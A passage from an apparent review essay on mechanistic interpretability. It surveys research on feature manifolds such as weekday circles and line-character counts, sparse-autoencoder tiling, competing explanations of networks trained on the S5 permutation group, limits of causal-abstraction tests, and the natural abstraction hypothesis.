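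If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, it could add two days by turning through two sevenths of the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 problems right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar problems with months, they got 125 and 143 right out of 144. GPT-2 also has the circle for weekdays but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

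The researchers tested whether the two larger models used their circles by moving the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, so that the rest of the activation couldn't reveal the original day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. The circle therefore carries the information about which day it is, but the model might not add days by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

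It is less clear that the days form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues pointed out that the activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

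### Counting the characters in a line

A character count is a better candidate for a concept without internal boundaries. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. In one example, each line can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. This is harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives text as a series of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word, and the numbers don't indicate how many letters each piece contains.

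The researchers first tried probes but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't thought to separate the current character count from the width of the line. They did better with a dictionary of 10 million entries from a relative of the SAE. Ten entries tracked the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and entries for positions further along the line covered wider ranges. Usually two were active at once, one weakening as the next strengthened, which suggested that they were pieces of a curve.

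To see the curve, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a single twisting line. A linear probe also predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along one direction. Folding the curve into six dimensions is a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. With 150 values on a straight line, either the activations at the far end would have to be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart, while giving each count its own dimension would take up 150 of them.

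The curve also makes the end of a line easy to detect. The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, rotate the curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between matching points on the curves from at most about 0.25 to close to 1. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

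Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary calculated from averages predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but not at predicting other text. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". The researchers also noticed that some of the heads responded to "@@", a marker used in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the line break even though it did not make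 the line longer. Impressively, the researchers could predict this mistake from their explanation of how the model counts.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Size alone did not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for a smaller Pythia model. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more. The best SAE latents for tracking position were again active only over limited ranges, and one in Llama was most active about 62 characters into the line. The automatically written descriptions of these latents sounded plausible but often didn't mention that the latents tracked position.

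The activations blur neighbouring counts together, even though each count is a whole number. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact count, the probes were typically off by about five characters. The curve therefore doesn't divide into 150 separate categories. There is no sharp line between 42 and 43, and nothing special about 55, where one of the dictionary entries stops.

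### How an SAE cuts up a curve

Covering a manifold with many SAE latents, each active on a small part of it, is called tiling. Suppose a network's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and n SAE latents point outwards from the centre at equal intervals. Each is active only on its own arc, so only one is active at a time. If a point is at an angle θ from the SAE latent's direction, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The average error around the circle is

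½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| SAE latents | Width of each arc | Mean squared error, one active | Mean summed strength, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Someone who inspected the smallest dictionary would report four categories, and someone who inspected the largest would report 24 for the same circle. Even with the number of SAE latents fixed, rotating all the directions by ten degrees would move every boundary without changing the error, so two training runs could produce different boundaries for every category and be equally accurate.

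The last column shows why an SAE might tile the circle even when it doesn't need to. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, four latents are enough to reproduce every point exactly. But the sparsity penalty depends on the latents' summed strength, which falls from 1.27 to 1.01 as the dictionary grows, so training still favours a finer division. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that the SAEs could keep reducing their loss slightly by dividing it more finely, until they had dozens of latents.

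This could use up SAE latents that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues assume that training puts each additional latent where it lowers the loss most. In one simulation, the most common feature is a manifold and the others are ordinary features that need one latent each. The ith most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, so representing it lowers the loss by about that much. If the loss on the manifold falls as n^−β with n latents, the nth latent lowers it by about β/n^(1+β).

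With β = 0.05 and n near 100 million, that saving is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as the saving from representing the 3-millionth ordinary feature. Beyond that point, cutting the manifold more finely saves more than learning another ordinary feature. The paper's simulated SAE had 100 million latents but found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, tiling stopped at only about two SAE latents per dimension, enough for a positive and a negative direction on each axis. Real activations seem to vary in distance too, since Engels and colleagues found that the circles in GPT-2 were closer to cones. Heavy tiling should also leave many SAE latents pointing in nearly identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in SAEs for a Gemma model.

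The line-break study is more evidence against runaway tiling. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that all of them divided the count curve in much the same way, which they call "in some sense *canonical*". They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the first piece begins. A circle has no starting point, so the toy circle is a poor guide to how much the pieces change with dictionary size. The agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that the boundaries belong to the model, because dictionaries trained under similar pressure towards sparsity could all introduce the same ones. Some pieces had also split further. Three entries covered roughly the same stretch, from 20 to 45 characters, but responded differently depending on the width of the line.

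### Nine manifolds in one model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for a wider range of concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and studied those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

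An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a few latents that span the space it occupies (two dimensions for a circle) and are all used for every point. It could also split the manifold into separate pieces, as in the table. Bhalla and colleagues instead found what they call dilution, in which many latents cover overlapping parts of the manifold and partly duplicate one another. As they added latents to the reconstruction, starting with the most useful, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

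Groups of SAE latents showed the shape of the manifold, though no single latent did. When the researchers compared different SAEs, the individual latents matched poorly, but on activations from a particular manifold, the SAEs gave closely matching positions for each point. This fits Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different SAEs may cut the same curve into different pieces.

A researcher then has to find out which SAE latents belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped them by how similar their directions are, which works if the pieces are small. With 24 SAE latents evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but with only four, neighbours are at right angles and look unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a model from the physics of magnets to measure whether each pair of SAE latents tends to be active together or to exclude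 one another, after accounting for how often each is active and for its links to the other latents. Either pattern can be a sign that the pair shares a manifold.

In a small test with three SAE latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method recovered the groups, but grouping by similarity of direction failed to. When applied to an SAE without labels, the method found manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. The researchers still describe grouping SAE latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

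### Building the shape into the tool

A more direct approach is to change what counts as one unit. A block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies to visual concepts, divides the dictionary into small groups of directions called blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes the assumed structure of an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε

The sum runs over the few concepts present in the input. D_g is the set of directions in block g, and ε is what remains unexplained. z_g is a short list of numbers that gives a position within the block, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would be a single number. The featurizer keeps the k blocks whose lists have the largest norm (geometric length) and sets the rest to zero.

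A single block with two directions would represent each point on the circle as z = (cos θ, sin θ). This reproduces every point exactly, and z always has length 1, so cutting the circle into pieces gains nothing. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a similar result for one feature in isolation. A wide enough block can contain the whole feature, and every optimal solution recovers the subspace that the feature occupies.

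Training on many features at once doesn't guarantee such a tidy result. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) cites an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram, who found that even known, artificial features could split across blocks, with two blocks capturing complementary parts of the same feature. GGF tries to fix this by connecting blocks to regions that people have annotated. That may produce more coherent blocks, but it brings human categories back into a method meant to find the network's own.

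These methods also assume in advance what shape a concept has. An ordinary SAE assumes that each concept is a single direction, and a block-sparse featurizer assumes that each one fits in a flat subspace of limited size. *Structuring Sparsity* acknowledges this and treats its model of activations as a hypothesis. Even a successful block reveals little about how the activations within it are arranged. Two directions can hold either a continuous circle or seven separate points, and a researcher who draws a smooth curve through seven points has added everything between them.

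### Testing the gaps between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested how a model responds to activations that lie between those for two weekdays. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and moved an activation around it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed rapidly on the way to the next. Earlier work by Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output, where few layers remain that could turn a gradual movement into a step. The stable regions around the days also extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like spokes.

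The researchers then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps. Time of day seemed likely after the "very early on Monday" result, but it moved the activations at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Pushing an activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the ring.

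Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring towards the other day. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

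So Llama seems to have boundaries between the days, and an SAE with one latent per day would have put them in the right places. This evidence suggests that latents for particular days are closer to the model's own units than a circle is, although Bhalla and colleagues had treated such latents as fragments of a circle. Researchers have to check what happens between the pieces, because they can't tell from the number and neatness of the pieces whether an SAE has cut up a continuous quantity or found real categories.

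The evidence for seven separate states has limits. Part of the step-like pattern arises because the model tends to predict the names of the days, which are separate words, though some of the pattern remained after the researchers removed those words from the calculation. They also say that a stable region may not always mark a place where real activations occur. Weekdays are also unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them.

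Character counts already pass part of the same test, because wrapped text produces activations all along the curve. Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether a model responds evenly to small movements along the curve, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

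## Group arithmetic: rival explanations of one small network

Researchers who disagree about a language model's weekday circle have no known answer to check against, because nobody knows in advance how the model computes which day comes two days after Monday. Some have turned to much smaller networks, trained on tasks that mathematicians understand completely. These networks should offer the best chance of checking an explanation against everything a network does. Yet three teams studied networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and published three different explanations.

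The task comes from a branch of algebra called group theory. Three objects in a row, A, B and C, can be reordered in six ways, counting the one that leaves them alone. Doing one reordering after another always has the same result as one of the six, and one of the six undoes each reordering. Mathematicians call a set of actions that combine like this a group. The order of the actions can matter. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while swapping the last two places first gives CAB.

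The teams concentrated on the 120 reorderings of five objects, a group known as S₅. The network receives two reorderings and must output the one that results from doing both. Each input identifies one of the 120 reorderings without describing how it moves the objects. There are usually 128 hidden neurons. Each one gets a number from each input, adds the two, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final table of weights turns these outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

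### The matrix explanation

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns reorderings into matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes how to move points in space, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing both movements. With three objects, each reordering corresponds to rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle with corners labelled A, B and C (or leaving it alone), which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, and call it irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations.

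On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing and has the highest possible trace. For three objects, the right answer scores 2, the three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the other two score −1.

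The network's outputs fitted this explanation well. In the main S₅ network, only two irreducible representations mattered. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using the traces in place of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also reconstructed ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden neurons. When they removed the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8).

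Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of evidence in networks trained on six other groups. But the representations a network used varied between training runs, even with identical data and architecture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, has since proved that training a two-layer network almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The proof helps explain why Chughtai and colleagues found neurons sorted neatly by representation, but it doesn't show that the neurons multiply matrices.

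The explanation was weakest for the multiplication step. Among the neurons that used the 4 × 4 matrices, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. Most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately, and 12.1% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons.

### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and looked at the two numbers each neuron received before it added them. Nearly every neuron received only a few distinct values, which the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

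We can see what the values stand for by sorting the six reorderings of three objects by where they send object A. Two keep it in first place, two move it to second and two move it to third. The two that keep A in first place form a smaller group, called a subgroup, and the three pairs are the cosets of that subgroup. Sorting the reorderings by which object ends up in a given place also produces cosets, usually different ones.

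A three-object version of one neuron shows how a network could calculate with cosets. Suppose the neuron tracks whether A ends up in third place. The first reordering moves A to place p, and the second moves whatever is in place q to third place, so A ends up third exactly when p = q. The neuron receives 2, 0 or −2 when p is 1, 2 or 3, and −2, 0 or 2 when q is 1, 2 or 3. These two numbers sum to zero exactly when p = q. If the sum is positive, the neuron activates and the final table lowers the score of every answer that puts A third. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With such a pair for every object and place, the network lowers the score of every answer except the right one.

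S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough for Stander and colleagues to compare every neuron with all of them. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the reorderings of six objects. More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of those hardly varied within a coset. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

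The explanation also implies that a neuron should work better if it responds to negative sums as well as positive ones, since what matters is whether the sum is zero. The researchers replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, even though one would normally expect such a change to damage a trained network. Reversing the signs of both incoming numbers left accuracy at 100%, since they still cancel in the same cases, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

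Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices in the weights, or any matrix multiplication. The one exception was the representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even, where each matrix is a single number. Most of the earlier evidence for matrices fits cosets just as well. We can see this in the three-object case by comparing the trace with the number of objects that an answer puts in the right place.

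| Possible answer | Trace | Objects in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Three answers that differ by a swap | 0 | 1 |
| Two answers that move every object | −1 | 0 |

The number of matching places is always one more than the trace, and this also holds for the 4 × 4 matrices for five objects. A good match between the traces and the outputs therefore can't show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts matching places. Reconstructing ρ(ab) from the neurons can't show this either, because anyone who knows where every object ends up can write down that matrix, whether or not the network computed it. Linear probes have the same limitation.

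Stander and colleagues also drew an argument from the weights. Two neurons that tracked the same coset had similar weights in the final table, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked related subgroups, such as the one that fixes A and the one that fixes B, even though the matrix explanation often puts such neurons in the same circuit. This suggests that the network itself distinguishes the cosets.

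### What both explanations missed

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that connects the two explanations. In the triangle example, this structure is a set of three arrows, one from the centre to each corner. Every matrix in the representation moves these arrows onto one another in the same way that the matching reordering rearranges the objects. Wu and colleagues call a set of arrows like this a ρ-set. For the 4 × 4 matrices of S₅, one ρ-set has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space.

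They found that each neuron's weights come from a pair of arrows, b and b′, together with a fixed arrow a that is the same for every neuron in the circuit. When the inputs are x and y, the neurons together give a possible answer z this score:

f(z) = −Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

The sum covers every pair of arrows, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression x⁻¹zy⁻¹ undoes both inputs from z. If z is right, the result is the identity, which leaves the arrows where they are. A pair contributes nothing if b and b′ are the same arrow, because b − b′ is then zero. A wrong answer moves some b′ onto the b it is paired with, which makes their product as large as possible and lowers the score.

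In the three-object case, suppose a · b is 1, 0 and −1 for the three arrows, the same pattern as the coset neuron's 2, 0 and −2. The right answer then scores 2, two of the swaps score 0.5, and the other three answers score −1. The traces in the table explain 80% of the variance in these scores. A researcher who compared only the outputs could easily conclude that this network was calculating traces.

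Wu and colleagues also put the explanations through a stricter test, using a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. Running an S₅ network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee some level of accuracy with less computation. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that version. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If that difference is too small to erase the lead, the real network must get that pair right. An incorrect explanation may weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

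For 45% of the S₅ networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than checking every pair. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. These results are good evidence that their own explanation is more complete. For the other 55%, the guarantee was below 95%, so the explanation may still leave something out, or the method of calculating the guarantee may set it too low.

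The three explanations may be more alike than they appear. According to the abstract of a talk listed by the Fields Institute, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, seemingly conflicting descriptions of such circuits all amount to an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. Even if that is true of the overall algorithm, the descriptions could still disagree about what individual neurons do, and only some of them predict the effects of changing the neurons.

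### Swapping a partial result between two runs

Each team chose its own interventions, but causal abstraction is a general standard for this kind of test. Researchers write an explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate quantities and map these quantities to parts of the network. The algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network if changing a quantity in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

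The usual test of an explanation is an interchange intervention, which takes part of an activation from one run and puts it into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6. We then repeat the run on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation that supposedly holds the partial sum with its value from the other run. If the explanation is right, the partial sum is now 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output.

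Getting 12 here would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if the activation held the sum of the last two numbers. Testing a bird probe without any penguins has the same problem. Swapping in a run on 4, 5 and 9 would separate the two explanations, because the result would be 15 if the activation held the sum of the last two and 12 under the other explanation.

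The choice of map also matters, because a network may spread a quantity over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed converting a layer's activation to new coordinates, making the swap there, and converting back. In most published work, the new coordinates are a linear transformation of the old ones, so straight lines stay straight.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any algorithm perfectly to any network under fairly weak assumptions, if there is no limit on the map between the two. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activation produces it. The formal definition of a match also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers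 on ordinary inputs.

Under these assumptions, if every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself and write the intermediate results into the new coordinates. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. One could then appear to show that the adding network doubles all three numbers, adds them and halves the total, even though the map is doing those steps.

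To test how much this matters in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated an experiment by Geiger and colleagues in which a network receives two pairs of items and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. With simple maps, the algorithms were easier to find in the network's first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Powerful maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

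In language models, they used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. Interchange accuracy measures a model's output after swaps, so a model can score 100% without giving the right answer on ordinary inputs.

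This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps can't match everything to everything, but they may miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Nonlinear maps can find that information, but they make a successful match almost meaningless.

An explanation may also fail to be unique for simpler reasons. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. Take a very small task, such as detecting whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check whether either switch is on while the other is off. Both algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs. There are only 12 ways to take an activation from one input and put it into a run on a different one, which may be too few tests to rule out every alternative.

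### Whether to expect a single explanation

Most researchers avoid the worst of this problem by using only linear maps. This assumes that networks store information linearly, which needs separate evidence. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a language model needed progressively simpler maps to reach perfect interchange accuracy as it trained. Instead of requiring linear maps, researchers could therefore report how complex a map had to be and compare it with the map an untrained network needs. That comparison would have exposed the matches with random networks, although nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much.

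Testing on new inputs would help for a similar reason. If a map has only memorised how to produce the right outputs, there is no reason to expect it to work on inputs it hasn't seen. The test can be unusually strict for the group networks, because researchers can check every possible input. For a language model, they have to choose the new inputs, and a poor choice could repeat the mistake of swapping in 4, 5 and 6.

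Evidence selects an equivalence class, a set of explanations that no available test can tell apart, so Joshi and colleagues recommend no longer expecting it to select exactly one explanation. The adding network might store the sum of the first two numbers, or it might store the total minus the third. These are always equal, so no experiment that changes only the stored number can separate the two descriptions. But the class can shrink when researchers find a new kind of test. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Replacing the neurons' function with the absolute value similarly helped separate the coset explanation from the matrix explanation, which gave no reason to expect an improvement.

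Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is one right explanation of a network's behaviour. Jaburi also worked on the ρ-set explanation. The paper uses the term ur-explanation for an ideal account of the behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer, so matching the outputs alone isn't enough.

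Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. They first apply it to the network, arguing that because it predicts new data accurately, it has probably captured real structure in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were wrong. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

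This is a reasonable response to the results with random networks, because an untrained network has no success to explain. It is less persuasive about uniqueness, because the matrix explanation made many successful predictions, and removing the parts it identified severely damaged the network's performance, yet a rival explanation explained more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the matrix explanation never met their standard, since it left 12.1% of the variance in its main group of neurons unexplained. But checking whether an explanation's steps match a network's activations requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a match means little when the map is unrestricted.

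Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and what the explanation is for. A rough account might be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee would need a much more precise one. A network could therefore carry out one definite computation that people have good reasons to describe in several ways. This narrows the disagreement with Williams and colleagues, who deny that there is one correct way to divide up a network. What Barez and colleagues call the ontology question remains, because someone still has to decide whether two descriptions disagree about the computation or only about how to divide it up.

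### Units that combine a role with its filler

A reordering assigns objects to places, and each neuron in the coset explanation tracks one combination of object and place, such as A in third place. Sentences similarly assign words to positions. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words in a different order, so a language model that only added up one direction for each word would represent them identically.

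McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by combining each word, or filler, with its position, or role. Their scheme gives every filler and every role its own vector. It combines each pair using the tensor product, which multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's, and then adds up the results for all the pairs.

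Suppose the vector for cats is (2, 1) and the vector for dogs is (1, 3). Adding them gives (3, 4) in either order. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), and we leave out the verb, the combined representation is the subject's numbers followed by the object's. That gives (2, 1, 1, 3) for "cats chase dogs" and (1, 3, 2, 1) for "dogs chase cats". Real role vectors needn't be this simple. The scheme also allows a linear transformation of the result, so the numbers may look meaningless even though the structure is still there.

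A network could instead use a separate direction for every combination, such as "cats as subject". With 10,000 words and ten roles, this would need 100,000 directions, whereas the role-and-filler scheme needs only 10,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues consider separate directions unlikely for this reason. If they are right, a sparse autoencoder that has a single entry for "cats as subject" has merged two parts that the network represents separately, much as it might merge a colour and a shape into "blue square".

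To test the scheme, they trained a model with this structure to imitate a network's internal representations, then replaced the network's own representations with the imitations. The output changed little or not at all, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They studied one of the language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

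Interventions also worked. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers changed the role of "clever" so that it described the object instead of the subject. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another test, they fitted the imitation to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. A map that had memorised individual combinations would be unlikely to generalise in this way.

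These results support the claim that networks build some representations from reusable parts. They are weaker evidence that the researchers have described those parts correctly, because the method learns the vectors for the roles but the researchers supply the roles. In "cats chase dogs", the cats are the subject, the chasers and the first animals mentioned, so a set of roles based on any of these would fit the sentence equally well. "Dogs are chased by cats" would help to distinguish between these sets of roles, because the dogs are the subject and come first, but the cats still do the chasing.

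## Natural latents: a theory of which abstractions different minds share

McCoy and colleagues had to choose the roles in "cats chase dogs" themselves, and more than one set of roles fitted the sentence. Wentworth hopes to settle choices like this by studying the world as well as the network. If some summaries of the world are better than the alternatives for almost any observer, people and networks should both end up using them. Researchers would then know in advance what to look for inside a network.

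### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It consists of three claims. The first is that the world has low-dimensional summaries, which means that a short list of numbers can predict most of what matters about a complicated system. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips, without tracking the electrons. The second is that different minds converge on the same summaries, and the third is that human concepts such as "tree" are among these shared summaries. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, since the same system might have many equally good summaries.

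In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of this research, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divide the claim about minds further. Two minds might be able to learn all the same concepts but use different ones. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would pick it up from a few examples. Concepts might also blend into each other. A rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, but a mind could in principle track two mixtures of these instead, such as their sum and difference, and so have the same information but different concepts. The hypothesis is that minds rarely do this, and that the concepts they use form a roughly discrete set.

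One argument for the hypothesis comes from how children learn words. A one-megabyte image is 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. To learn an arbitrary rule for which of them show a dog, a child would need a label for nearly every one. Children need only about one to five examples, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and other people must have much the same list. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they may do so because their brains are similar. Comparisons between neural networks, which a later section covers, are a better test of whether very different minds converge on the same concepts.

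### Why a gas has so few useful summaries

Wentworth's favourite example is the box of gas from the first section. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to describe the position and velocity of each one. Almost all of this information soon becomes useless. When two molecules collide, a small error in their estimated positions becomes a larger error in their predicted paths. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after 19 collisions, which a molecule of air goes through in a few billionths of a second.

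Collisions inside a sealed, insulated box don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains that these quantities soon contain all the information anyone can still use to predict how the molecules move. An observer who knows them can use a standard formula, the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, to work out how common each molecular speed is, but not which molecule has which speed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shares Wentworth's hopes but has criticised the mathematics, adds that a slightly more intelligent observer wouldn't find another quantity that slightly improved the predictions. The only way to do better is to know the starting positions almost perfectly and simulate every collision.

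The argument depends on the physics of the gas and very little on the observer. Wentworth generalised part of it in a result called the Telephone Theorem, named after the whispering game. If information passes through a long enough chain of steps, the only information that survives is what each step passes on almost perfectly. But a gas at equilibrium is an unusually easy case. Trees and dogs have no obvious conserved quantity, so Wentworth needed a definition that also covered them.

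### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides such a definition. A latent here is a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, that a model uses to explain what it observes. (This meaning is unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.) A natural latent satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

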